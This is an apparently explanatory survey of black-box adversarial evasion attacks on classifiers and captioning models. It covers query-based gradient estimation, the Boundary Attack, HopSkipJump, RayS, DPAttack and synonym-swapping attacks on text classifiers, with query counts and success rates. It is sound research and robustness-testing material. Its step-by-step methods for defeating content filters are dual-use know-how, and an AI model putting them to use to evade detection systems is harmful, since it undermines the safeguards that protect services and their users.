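# Black-box adversarial attacks on systems that return class labels or free text

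## What a black-box attacker can see and change

A black-box adversarial attack changes an input step by step to make a machine-learning system err, using only the outputs that the system returns. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, classes such attacks as evasion because the attacker alters only the input to a finished model, not the model or its training data. Researchers use the same procedures to test systems. A classifier that does well on ordinary photographs may fail after changes too small for a person to notice, and a black-box attack measures how far someone with a customer's access could exploit this.

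An attacker might send a photograph of a dog to any of three systems. A detector answers "dog" or "no dog", a classifier picks a label from a list of a thousand, and a captioner writes a sentence such as "a brown dog lying on a sofa". The target system is the one under attack. A query is one input sent to the target system, together with the output it returns.

### The altered input

An adversarial example, as Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, define it, is an input "slightly perturbed to cause misclassification". Write x for the photograph as a list of pixel values and δ for the list of changes, so that the target system receives x + δ. A perturbation bound ε then caps the size of δ, and there are two common ways to measure that size:

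- the maximum-change norm, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any single value;
- the Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²), is the straight-line distance between the two images.

The choice of norm affects which changes an attacker can make. Ilyas and colleagues ran their main tests with a maximum-change bound of 0.05. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this bound lets the attacker shift every value in the image by 0.05, but not move even one value from 0 to 1. A Euclidean bound of 1 would allow the single-value change, which has a Euclidean norm of 1, but not the shift of every value. In an image of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, that shift changes 268,203 values and has a Euclidean norm of about 26.

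The bound on δ is meant to keep the correct label the same. If a photograph is altered until it really shows a cat, a classifier that answers "cat" has made no mistake. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) note in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, that the attacks they cover assume x and x + δ have the same true label. No such norm is available for text. Words are discrete, as NIST notes, and the altered sentence has to keep its meaning. Some image attacks also don't require a small norm. In *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026) overwrite a few patches of the picture with noise, which a viewer may well notice, and limit the number of patches instead.

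An untargeted attack succeeds if the output is wrong in any way, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the output is the one the attacker chose. For a classifier f, a true label y and a chosen label t, an untargeted attack needs f(x + δ) ≠ y and a targeted attack needs f(x + δ) = t. These conditions are the same for the dog detector, because "no dog" is the only wrong answer. For the classifier with a thousand labels, an untargeted attack succeeds with any of 999 labels and a targeted attack with only one.

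### Access and its price

A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, including its architecture and parameters. This makes it possible to compute the gradient, the direction in input space along which a chosen score changes fastest, and use it to decide how to change the input. A black-box attacker can at most query the model and observe its outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge or access, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters, or having one component of the system.

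Several things can limit how many queries an attacker makes. Suya and colleagues list rate limits, fees and the attacker's wish to avoid suspicion. Ilyas and colleagues report that in 2018 the company Clarifai charged upwards of 2.40 dollars per thousand predictions for its indecent-image detector, after the first 2,500, so an attack with a million queries would have cost about 2,400 dollars. An attacker with an encrypted copy of the model on their own hardware may be able to query it without limit, while a malware author may be unable to test anything on the victim's filter beforehand. The query budget is the largest number of queries the attacker may make. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) includes it in the attacker's task, which is to start from a correctly classified input and find an adversarial example within the perturbation bound in at most n queries. An attack success rate, the share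 of attacked inputs for which the attack reaches its goal, means little without both the query budget and the perturbation bound.

### What comes back

Outputs differ in how much numerical detail they carry. The replies below are invented, and run from the richest form to the poorest.

| Form of output | Reply to the dog photograph | What a small change to the photograph can move |
|---|---|---|
| All class scores | dog 0.91, wolf 0.05, fox 0.01, and so on through every class | Every score |
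| Some scores | dog 0.91, wolf 0.05 | The scores shown, and which classes appear |
| Ranked labels | dog, wolf, fox | The order of the list, and which classes appear |
| One label | dog | The label, if the input lies close to a decision boundary |
| Yes-or-no verdict | yes | The verdict, if the input lies close to the decision boundary |

The top two rows are score outputs. The others are label-only outputs, which consist of a class or a ranked list of classes without confidences. A decision boundary is the surface in input space where the returned label changes.

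Commercial systems do not always fit a single row of the table. The Google Cloud Vision service that Ilyas and colleagues attacked in 2018 returned a list whose length varied from image to image, with "confidence scores" that seemed to be neither probabilities nor the raw values from which a classifier computes them. Google also published no full list of the labels, so the attacker faced an open label set, which outsiders could not enumerate in advance. The number of classes does not determine how much numerical detail a system returns. Clarifai's detector had only two classes but returned a probability, which gives an attacker more useful information than the single word returned by a thousand-class classifier.

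Attackers need more queries when they see less of the model's output. Ilyas and colleagues attacked one image classifier under three of these conditions, with randomly chosen target labels and the same perturbation bound. The median successful attack took 11,550 queries with all class scores, 49,624 with only the top label and its score, and about 2.7 million with the top label alone. The success rates fell much less, from 99.2% to 93.6% to 90%, though the last figure is based on 100 images and the others on 1,000. Methods have improved since. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) puts strong score-based attacks at dozens of queries and label-only ones at thousands, while *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) puts label-only attacks at up to tens of thousands. These are round figures for whole families of attacks, so they are better evidence of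 the gap's direction than of its size.

Suya and colleagues found only one published attack designed for partial scores, so they built a second by adapting a strong attack that normally reads the full set of scores. They tested it on targeted tasks with a limit of 100,000 queries and access to only the top label's score. It clearly beat the earlier method but did worse than an existing attack that reads only the label. Extra information cannot make the task harder, since an attacker can ignore the score, so the result must reflect that researchers had worked on the two ends of the table and neglected the middle. The table ranks settings by what an attacker learns from one query, which does not always match how well existing attacks perform.

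### Why free text does not fit

The table has no row for the captioner. Ranked by how much information its output can carry, it would belong near the top. One label out of a thousand carries at most about 10 bits, whereas ten words drawn from a vocabulary of ten thousand could in principle carry about 130. But the caption doesn't come with a score that measures the attacker's progress. If "a brown dog lying on a sofa" becomes "a brown dog lying on a bed", the attacker can't tell from the reply whether the system is any closer to writing "cat".

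*Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives two reasons against treating each caption as a class. The number of classes would be enormous and could exceed the number of training images, and captions with the same meaning would count as different classes. The second problem is more serious. "A dog rests on a couch" is correct but shares few words with the original caption, while "a brown cat lying on a sofa" is wrong but differs by only one word. Counting changed words would therefore rate the wrong caption as closer to the original.

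Their own attack, a white-box one, shows which ingredient is missing. A captioner writes word by word, and at each position it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary. With access to the inside of the model, the attacker can add up the logarithms of the probabilities of the words S₁, S₂, … of a chosen caption S:

log P(S | x + δ) = Σ log P(Sₜ | x + δ, S₁, …, Sₜ₋₁)

This sum rises smoothly as the image approaches one that would produce the caption. Chen and colleagues maximised a closely related quantity and obtained the exact target caption, picked at random, in 95.8% of cases. A captioner that published these probabilities would therefore give an attacker a score, much as a classifier does. Text-only output, meaning generated text without token probabilities (a token is a word or a piece of one), removes that score.

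An attacker targeting a system that returns free text also has to choose what counts as success. Ai and colleagues define an untargeted attack on a caption as successful when the text differs from the text for the clean image, and a targeted one as successful when the text matches the preset text exactly. Taken literally, the first definition would count the harmless "couch" caption as a success, although the system made no relevant error. Their algorithm actually uses a threshold of similarity in meaning to decide when to stop. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), which describes an attack on models that take both images and text, counts a targeted attack as successful when a similarity rating between two captions reaches a chosen threshold of 0.3, and separately reports how many of three chosen keywords the caption mentions or implies.

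### Three ways to proceed

When a classifier returns all its scores, a standard approach is to lower the margin. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 59 black-box attacks, defines the margin for an untargeted attack as the score of the true label minus the highest score of any other label. For the first reply in the table, the margin is 0.91 − 0.05 = 0.86. Once it falls below zero, the label is no longer "dog". For a targeted attack, the margin is the highest score of any label other than the target minus the target's score.

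One way to lower the margin is to estimate its gradient from queries. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, state the usual estimator. Let L(x) be the margin at x. The attacker draws m random directions u₁, …, uₘ, moves the image a small distance μ along each, and records how the margin responds:

g = (1/m) Σ ((L(x + μuᵢ) − L(x)) / μ) · uᵢ

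Directions that raised the margin get a positive weight in the average and those that lowered it get a negative one, so g points roughly toward a higher margin. The attacker takes a step against g, moves the result back inside the perturbation bound if necessary, and repeats the process. Using random directions keeps the number of queries manageable. Ilyas and colleagues calculate that measuring the gradient one pixel value at a time, with two queries for each, would take 536,406 queries for a single step on a 299-by-299 colour image. They instead used 50 queries per estimate, which gives a crude estimate but lets the attacker make many of them.

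Hill climbing does not use a gradient, so it also works on systems that have none to estimate. The attacker proposes a random change, queries the target system, and keeps the change only if the margin fell. Each trial takes one query, and well-chosen changes make up for the lack of a gradient to follow. *Random Logit Scaling* reports, for example, that the Square Attack, which alters square blocks of the image, often needs only a few dozen queries. In the evidence Suya and colleagues collected, hill climbing and its relatives tend to do better when the bound on the change is fixed, especially under the maximum-change norm, while gradient estimation does better when the aim is the smallest possible change.

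The remaining route is transfer. The attacker uses white-box methods to build an adversarial example against a surrogate, a model under their own control that does the same task, and then submits the example to the target. This can work because models trained for the same task often have similar decision boundaries. Building the example requires no interaction with the target, which *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) gives as the reason for the interest in transfer. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) stresses that transfer does not guarantee success, and says the same of known black-box attacks in general. Targeted examples transfer worst. In an earlier attack on Clarifai that Ilyas and colleagues cite, 18% of them transferred. Many attackers therefore combine the routes, using a surrogate to find a promising starting point before they query the target.

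Gradient estimation and hill climbing both need a feedback signal, the number or ordering that the attacker derives from outputs to decide which change to keep. If the attacker sees only the label "dog" instead of the margin, both methods stall. Every small change to the photograph returns "dog" again, so the estimator's differences are all zero and no proposal looks better than another. The attacker is on a plateau, a region of inputs where small changes leave the feedback signal unchanged. Attacks guided by a yes-or-no verdict escape the plateau by working along the decision boundary, where small changes do alter the answer. This works for the detector, but the classifier with a thousand labels has many such boundaries, and most of them do not lead to the label a targeted attacker wants. The captioner may reword its sentence at every query without making a mistake. For both the classifier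 and the captioner, the attacker still needs a number to improve.

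## Attacks guided by a yes-or-no verdict

Attacks guided by a verdict avoid the plateau around the dog photograph by starting on the other side of the decision boundary. The attacker takes an image that already gets "no dog", however little it resembles the photograph, and brings it closer to the photograph for as long as the verdict holds. Write φ(x′) = +1 if the target system gives the image x′ the verdict the attacker wants, and −1 if it does not. In this notation, the general problem that Zheng and colleagues set out is

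minimise D(x, x′) subject to φ(x′) = +1,

where x is the photograph and D is a distance such as the Euclidean norm of x′ − x. The attacker has both images and can compute D without a query. The target system only has to settle whether a candidate image is allowed, and one bit is enough for that.

An untargeted attack usually starts from random noise. It can also start from the original photograph, mixed with an increasing share of noise until the verdict changes. A targeted attack starts from an image of the chosen class. The verdict on the starting image can be correct. For example, an attack on a photograph of a dog can start from a photograph of an empty sofa, which the system correctly labels "no dog". The image becomes an adversarial example only once it looks like the dog photograph and still gets "no dog".

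### Locating the boundary

Suppose the photograph and a noise image are 10 units apart in Euclidean distance, and the verdict changes 3.7 units from the photograph on the straight line between them. The attacker doesn't know this number and first queries the midpoint, an equal blend of the two images. The answer is "no dog", so the change is less than 5 units from the photograph. The next three queries, at 2.5, 3.75 and 3.125 units, return "dog", "no dog" and "dog". After four queries the attacker knows that the verdict changes between 3.125 and 3.75 units from the photograph.

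This is a binary search. Each query halves the interval, so the original 10 units shrink to 10/2ᵏ after k queries, or just under 0.01 after ten. Searching the line in steps of 0.01 could take 1,000 queries. The attacker keeps the end of the interval on the "no dog" side, because only that image satisfies the constraint. If the line crosses the boundary several times, the search finds one crossing, which may not be the closest to the photograph.

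An image 3.7 units away may still be visibly noisy, and more halving will not improve it. The attacker has to find a direction in which the boundary is closer.

### A random walk

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, the first such method to work on large image classifiers. The attack is a random walk with rejection. At each step, the attacker draws random noise, scales it to a small fraction of the current image's distance from the photograph, and adjusts it so that adding it leaves that distance unchanged. If the resulting image still gets "no dog", the attacker also tries a small move straight toward the photograph. The attacker discards any move that changes the verdict.

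The attacker uses the acceptance rate to set the step sizes. Close to a flat stretch of boundary, about half of all random sideways moves should keep the verdict. If far fewer do, the steps are long enough for the boundary's curvature to matter, and the attacker shortens them. If half or more do, the attacker lengthens them. The inward step follows a similar rule, and the walk ends when that step is close to zero.

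Brendel and colleagues compared the Boundary Attack with white-box attacks on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with a thousand labels. The Boundary Attack's median squared change per pixel value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, against 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for the white-box method DeepFool and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for that of Carlini and Wagner. The second comparison makes the Boundary Attack look better than it should because, as Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) point out in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, the Carlini-Wagner attack had run with one fixed value of a constant that its users normally tune for each image. When they tuned the constant, the Carlini-Wagner attack reached an average Euclidean distance of 1.94, against 3.77 for the Boundary Attack after about 261,000 queries.

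The walk also takes many queries. Brendel and colleagues counted an average of 1.2 million per image before it stopped improving, although it can produce a convincing image much sooner. In one targeted example, after about 10,000 queries, people would clearly see a tiger cat in an image the classifier still labeled "Dalmatian". Ten walks toward the same photograph from different starting points ended in essentially two different images. The result therefore depends somewhat on chance, though in this example the two images were about equally close to the photograph.

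Brendel and colleagues note that the walk can use any yes-or-no criterion, including one based on the share of wrongly transcribed words, provided that the attacker can find one input that meets it. They also attacked two Clarifai models, which recognise brands and celebrities, using only the top name each returned. Most of these images needed far larger changes than the images used against ResNet-50, and some had slightly visible noise.

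### A distance the attacker can measure

The random walk uses each verdict only to accept or reject a move. Cheng and colleagues combined several verdicts into a number that varies gradually. For a direction θ in input space, let g(θ) be the distance from the photograph to the nearest image in that direction with the wanted verdict:

g(θ) = min { λ > 0 : φ(x + λθ/‖θ‖) = +1 }

The attacker then looks for the direction with the smallest g. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the boundary is a straight line whose nearest point lies 3 units from the photograph. The distance to the boundary at angle α from the shortest path is 3/cos α, which is 6 units at 60 degrees and about 6.19 at 61 degrees. A single query at a fixed distance would probably return the same verdict in both directions, but g differs by 0.19, so the attacker knows which way to turn. This replaces a step function with a continuous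 one, though each value of g takes several queries.

To measure g in the first direction, the attacker moves outward in equal steps until the verdict changes, then repeatedly halves the last interval to locate the change. Each later direction differs only slightly from the one before, so the attacker starts at the previous distance, moves in or out by 1% at a time until the verdict changes, and halves again. The attacker can then reuse the gradient estimator for scores, replacing the margin with g and small changes to the image with small turns of θ. Cheng and colleagues averaged the estimate over 20 random directions. If each distance takes about ten queries, one averaged estimate takes around 200.

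The search provably reaches a stationary point, where no small turn shortens the distance to first order, if the gradient of g changes gradually and the distances are accurate enough. The number of iterations needed to reduce the average squared gradient to τ² grows in proportion to d/τ², where d is the number of pixel values. A stationary point may still be far from the best direction overall.

In tests by Cheng and colleagues on 100 images with ResNet-50, their attack reached an average distance of 4.71 from the originals after about 127,000 queries, against 5.98 for the Boundary Attack after about 123,000. But in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the Boundary Attack ended slightly closer to the originals. Cheng and colleagues also attacked boosted decision trees, which have no useful gradient even for someone with full access to the model. Their attack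 still found small adversarial changes with about 30,000 queries, because it only requires the distance to the boundary to vary smoothly.

### Estimating which way the boundary faces

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, returned to the boundary itself and made use of the rejected moves that the random walk throws away. From a point xₜ on the boundary, the attacker sends B probes a small distance r away in random directions u₁, …, u_B and averages the directions, weighted by the verdicts:

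v = (1/B) Σ φ(xₜ + ru_b) · u_b

Suppose the boundary in two dimensions is vertical, with "no dog" to its right. Four probes go in the directions (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), ignoring their common length. The two on the right get +1 and the two on the left get −1. Reversing the left-hand directions and averaging all four gives (1, 0), which points straight into the "no dog" region. No single verdict was enough to find this direction, and the failed probes contributed as much as the successful ones.

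Moving deeper into that region first takes the image farther from the photograph, but the search back then reaches the boundary at a closer point. In a two-dimensional example, the photograph is at (0, 0), the boundary is the vertical line three units to its right, and the current image is at (3, 4), 5 units from the photograph. A move of 3 units along the estimated direction leads to (6, 4). A binary search from there back toward the photograph meets the boundary at (3, 2), 3.6 units from the photograph. Another round leads to (6, 2) and back to (3, 1), at 3.2 units. The closest point on the boundary is 3 units away.

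The attacker first tries a long move and halves it until the resulting image keeps the verdict. The first round uses 100 probes, and later rounds use more to reduce the noise in the average. When the probes fall unevenly on the two sides of the boundary, subtracting the average verdict from each weight also reduces that noise.

The probe distance r must be short enough to limit the effect of the boundary's curvature, but long enough that the probes don't all land on the same side if the binary search stopped slightly off the boundary. For an image with d pixel values, Chen and colleagues therefore set r to the current distance divided by d, and for the Euclidean norm they continue the binary search until the interval is a fraction d^(−3/2) of its starting length. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, the search takes about 26 queries instead of ten.

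They also bound the error of the estimate. Let S be the margin with its sign reversed, so that S is positive where the wanted verdict holds, and let K limit how fast its gradient can change. At the boundary, the cosine of the angle between the expected estimate and the true gradient of S is at least

1 − 9K²r²d² / (8‖∇S‖²)

This approaches 1 (perfect alignment) as r shrinks. The bound applies to the expected value, so an estimate from a small batch of probes can still point far from the correct direction.

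Chen and colleagues compared the three constructions in untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with 100 images. The table gives the median Euclidean distance at each query count.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| Distance objective g(θ) | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

For images of this size, a distance of 0.84 means a typical change of about half a brightness level out of 255 in each value. HopSkipJump performs best at every query count, but the order of the older attacks depends on the number of queries. At 20,000 queries the random walk does better than the distance objective, while Cheng and colleagues found the reverse at over 100,000. They reported averages instead of medians and used different images, so neither result shows which is better in general.

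### Searching over signs

These methods were developed for the Euclidean norm and work less well under the maximum-change norm. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) presents an attack designed for the maximum-change norm. Successful attacks under this norm tend to change every pixel value by the full amount allowed, so the attacker only needs to choose whether to add or subtract that amount for each value. For an image with d pixel values, the attacker can therefore search among 2ᵈ directions without estimating a gradient.

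The search starts with every sign set to plus. The attacker flips the signs in a block of values and queries the model once at the shortest boundary distance found so far. If the image no longer gets the wanted verdict, the boundary is probably farther away in the new direction, and the attacker drops the flip. The attacker runs a binary search to measure the new, shorter distance only if the verdict holds, so most bad candidates take one query each. The blocks start large and shrink with every pass, because neighbouring values often need the same sign.

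With a maximum change of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries, RayS succeeded on 99.8% of 1,000 images against ResNet-50, with a median of 296 queries. HopSkipJump succeeded on 19.9%. Its median was lower, at 183 queries, because it covers only the few easy images on which the attack succeeded. On Inception v3, another classifier with a thousand labels, RayS reached 98.9% with a median of 370 queries.

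Chen and Gu also found cases in which RayS, using only the verdict, was more effective than a white-box attack. They tested it on five classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples, with up to 40,000 queries per image. One classifier still labeled 75.3% of images correctly under a standard white-box attack with 100 gradient steps, but only 46.9% under RayS. Their explanation is that a white-box attack follows a loss function, which only approximates success and can favor changes that never cause a misclassification. RayS instead compares images on the decision boundary, where the one closer to the original is always better. However, the same white-box attack was slightly more effective against a classifier trained by the most established method, leaving 50.6% of images correctly labeled, compared with 54.0% under RayS.

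### The 2026 low-cost attack

Later work on sign search focused on very small query budgets, such as 50 queries, which is too few for HopSkipJump to complete its first batch of probes. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents DPAttack, which differs from RayS in its starting direction and in the blocks it flips.

To build the starting direction, the attacker cuts the photograph into small squares and describes each as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. The attacker measures how strongly each pattern varies from square to square, draws random noise in the same proportions, turns it back into pixels and keeps only the sign of each value. The idea is that classifiers are most sensitive to the patterns that vary most in ordinary pictures. On ResNet-50, the largest change to any pixel value needed to reach the boundary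 averaged 0.078 in this direction, compared with 0.518 in the all-plus direction from which RayS starts. The attack is therefore close to succeeding on many images before it begins searching over signs.

The evidence for the underlying idea is mixed. For one vision transformer, sensitivity and variation correlated at 0.81 to 0.93 across the three colour channels. For ResNet-50, the correlation was above 0.9 in the two colour-difference channels but only 0.03 in brightness, the channel to which Liu and colleagues found classifiers most sensitive. The short starting distance measured on ResNet-50 may have another cause.

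The noise comes in patches of equal sign. RayS's equal blocks would cut across these patches and mix values that need opposite changes. DPAttack treats each unbroken run of equal signs as one unit and flips groups of units. An image with about 150,000 values has 6,000 to 20,000 units, depending on the size of the squares. The attacker compares two flipped candidates at a time, as in an earlier attack called ADBA, but keeps promising candidates that ADBA would discard.

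Liu and colleagues tested 200 images on ResNet-50 with a maximum change of 0.05. The DPAttack figures are for the version that chooses the square size separately for each image.

| Query budget | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

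At the largest budget, the median successful attack took 39 queries with DPAttack, 102 with ADBA and 263 with RayS. DPAttack's advantage is large below 100 queries but mostly gone by 1,000, where a difference of four percentage points is only eight images. Chance also affects the results. In the same test, HopSkipJump's success rate fell from 23.0% to 21.0% when its budget rose from 3,000 to 5,000 queries.

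Drawing the starting noise takes no queries, but choosing the size of the squares takes about 15 per image on ordinary classifiers and 25 on hardened ones. Liu and colleagues still describe the start as free of queries. A version with a fixed size succeeded on 20.5% of images within five queries, though they had picked that size for its average success across the budgets tested. On a hardened classifier for the same kind of images, both versions succeeded on only about half within 1,000 queries, compared with 44.5% for RayS.

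They also attacked four commercial image-labelling services and report success on 75% to 100% of images, with median query counts of 21 to 23. These success rates call for more caution because such a service can replace "dog" with "puppy", which gives the attacker a new label even though the service has made no error.

Liu and colleagues claim that sign-flipping attacks approximate a white-box method that moves every pixel value by the full allowed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign. Their theorem shows that enough random sign patterns will include one that points roughly the right way. The number the theorem requires grows exponentially with image size. For a 50% chance of a cosine of 0.1 on a 32-by-32 colour image, their formula gives about 15 trillion patterns, so the theorem shows that such a search can succeed in principle but not that it is practical.

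The more useful results compare ways of grouping the signs. Suppose the true gradient signs form K connected blocks B₁, …, B_K. Liu and colleagues show that the number of steps needed to find them with equal cuts grows at least as fast as Σ log₂(d/|B_k|), while the number needed with their own units grows no faster than Σ γ_k, where γ_k counts the units that overlap block k. With d = 150,000 values and blocks of one value each, these bounds come to about 17 steps per block for equal cuts and one for their units.

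The proof assumes that neighbouring signs agree and that the starting direction already tends toward the correct one. The paper's own measurements cast doubt on the first assumption, because among the largest 2% of gradient values, blocks of equal sign were only one or two values long. If a unit covers several values that need different signs, flipping it cannot correct them all. An experiment on 1,000 images supports the grouping better than the proof does. The search direction stayed closer to the true gradient signs with the new units than with units of equal size.

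### Text, where no line joins two inputs

Text is discrete, so an attacker can't take the midpoint of two sentences or move a small step from one towards the other. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) describes an attack that follows the same sequence of steps as the image attacks but replaces geometric distance with similarity in meaning. The attack maximises similarity to the original text while keeping the label wrong. The attacker computes the similarity, so again only checking the label requires queries.

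The attacker first changes more words than necessary, going through a random 30% of the positions and replacing each word with a random synonym of the same part of speech, from a list of at most 50, until the label changes. For example, the invented review "The plot is dull and the acting is quite poor" might become "The storyline is drab and the acting is quite meagre", and a classifier might switch from "negative" to "positive".

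The attacker then restores original words, a step that replaces the binary search. The attacker puts each original word back on its own and queries the result. Suppose "plot" and "dull" can each be restored without losing the wrong label, but "poor" cannot. The attacker ranks the words that passed by how much similarity they recover, restores them one after another until the label reverts, and keeps the last text with the wrong label. The words must also be tested together because two that can each be restored alone may revert the label in combination.

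A genetic algorithm then improves the wording. It keeps a population of altered texts, mixes words from pairs of them, and tries other synonyms or the original word at changed positions. It keeps only candidates that the classifier still mislabels, and is more likely to choose those closer in meaning to the original as parents. Trying every synonym at one position can take about 50 queries.

Maheshwary and colleagues tested their attack against five models on seven datasets and report that it succeeded more often and changed fewer words than earlier attacks, some of which had access to scores. Many earlier attacks stopped once the label changed, while this one goes on to undo unnecessary replacements, so the result does not mean that scores are useless for text.

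### What the search takes for granted

All these attacks must start from an input that already gets a label the attacker wants. Noise usually works for an untargeted attack on an image classifier, but in text the attacker may replace 30% of the words without changing the label, and then has no successful input to refine by restoring original words. A targeted attack among many classes needs an example of the target class, and Chen and colleagues warn that an arbitrary example can trap the search far from the best result.

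Shukla, Sahu and colleagues (2021), in *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, do not need a starting point. They search among changes that are already small enough, score each one −1 for failure or 0 for success, and use a statistical model to choose each query. Every score before the first success is −1, so the model can do little more than steer the search away from changes already tried. To make this practical, they describe the change to a 224-by-224 image with as few as 972 numbers instead of 150,528, and they aim to use fewer than 1,000 queries.

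The verdict must also be stable. If one answer in a binary search is wrong, the attacker discards the half that contains the boundary and never returns to it. With a 2% chance of error per query, a search of ten queries has an 18% chance of at least one wrong answer. HopSkipJump's averaging tolerates errors better, since a few wrong verdicts among 100 probes barely change the estimated gradient direction, but its binary searches are as vulnerable to a wrong answer as any other. All the query counts above also assume that every query is an equal burden on the attacker, whatever the answer.

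Finally, the attack must be able to follow the boundary in small steps. At a distance of 10 units, HopSkipJump's probe rule changes a typical pixel value in a 224-by-224 image by less than a millionth. A service that accepts only ordinary image files, with 256 levels per value, would round nearly all such probes to the same picture and return the same verdict for them.

Zheng and colleagues found, however, that the models with smoother boundaries resisted query attacks better than those with fragmented ones, and that images far from the boundary took more queries to attack. Although a smooth boundary is easier to follow, a fragmented one may pass closer to the image.

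## From two classes to many

A classifier with a thousand labels gives a yes-or-no verdict as soon as the attacker asks a yes-or-no question about the label. With f for the classifier, y for the true label and t for the chosen one, the verdicts for the two goals on an image x′ are:

- untargeted: φ(x′) = +1 if f(x′) ≠ y, and −1 if f(x′) = y;
- targeted: φ(x′) = +1 if f(x′) = t, and −1 if f(x′) ≠ t.

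The untargeted verdict merges the 999 wrong labels into a single class, while the targeted verdict merges the 999 labels other than t, including the true one. Either way, the attacker faces a binary problem and can run the Boundary Attack or HopSkipJump by changing only φ. The distance objective of Cheng and colleagues also carries over, with g(θ) now the distance in direction θ to the nearest image labeled t. If the system can decline to answer, the attacker also has to decide whether a refusal counts as a wrong label.

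Targeted and untargeted attacks have the same goal only when there are two classes, as with the dog detector. With three or more, every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, but an untargeted attack can succeed with a label other than the target. The smallest change that causes any wrong label is therefore the smallest of the changes needed to reach each wrong label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the Carlini-Wagner attack, distinguishes three ways to pick the target: a random wrong label, the easiest wrong label and the hardest. An attacker can solve the untargeted problem by trying every wrong label and keeping the easiest.

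### Margins and the nearest boundary

With s_j for the score of class j, the two margins that Zheng and colleagues define are, in symbols:

- untargeted: Δ = s_y − max over j ≠ y of s_j;
- targeted: Δ = max over j ≠ t of s_j, minus s_t.

Suppose the dog photograph gets the scores dog 2.0, cat 1.6 and fish −1.0. The untargeted margin is 0.4, and the targeted margin is 0.4 for "cat" and 3.0 for "fish". With only two classes, both formulas reduce to s_y − s_t.

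An attacker who sees only a label can still use these formulas by assigning a score of 1 to the returned label and 0 to all others. The untargeted margin is then 1 for "dog" and −1 for any other label, while the "fish" margin is −1 for "fish" and 1 for any other label. These are the two verdicts with their signs reversed, so a classifier with a thousand classes gives the attacker the same step function, and the same plateau, as the dog detector.

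For a linear classifier, the scores also give distances. Let s_j = w_j·x + b_j, where w_j is the list of weights for class j and b_j a constant. The boundary between the true class and class j is the flat surface where their scores are equal, and the nearest boundary lies at a distance of

min over j ≠ y of (s_y − s_j) / ‖w_y − w_j‖.

If all the weight differences in the example have norm 1, the "cat" score can equal the "dog" score at a distance of 0.4, which is far enough for an untargeted attack. The "fish" score can't equal the "dog" score at any distance below 3.0, and the closest "fish" image is farther away than that because the "fish" score must also exceed the "cat" score. Along the direction in which the "fish" score gains fastest on the "dog" score, the "cat" score gains on it half as fast, so the label is "dog" for the first 0.8 units, "cat" from there to 5.2, and "fish" beyond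 5.2. The closest "fish" image lies in another direction, about 3.26 units away, where all three scores are equal.

An attacker with full access to a neural network can approximate it as linear over a short step. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) presents a white-box attack that uses this approximation to find the nearest class boundary at every iteration. This takes one derivative for every pair of class and pixel value, or about 150 million for a thousand classes and a 224-by-224 colour image. A version that needs less computation moves towards the boundary with one fixed wrong class, but still accepts any misclassification. When repeated for ten candidate classes, this version was almost always more effective on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, though not on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The boundary that looks nearest is therefore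 not always the best one to pursue, even when any misclassification is acceptable.

### More classes help one goal and hinder the other

If the other scores and weights stay the same, a new class adds a term to the minimum over j, so the nearest boundary can move closer but not farther away. Training on more classes also changes those scores and weights, but theoretical and experimental results mostly show lower robustness with more classes. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) derives an upper bound on robustness that falls as the number of equally likely classes grows. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that MNIST classifiers trained on more digit classes were less robust, whether or not the total number of training images was fixed. The experiment used MNIST because accuracy on unaltered images stays similar as the number of classes changes.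 *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports the same trend on three datasets.

Comparisons between unlike datasets are harder to interpret. In *From Attack to Defense* (2024), a query attack called SimBA needed more noise on datasets with fewer classes, as the theory would suggest. But the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump needed smaller changes on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet, which has far more classes. ImageNet images are also much larger, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of classes.

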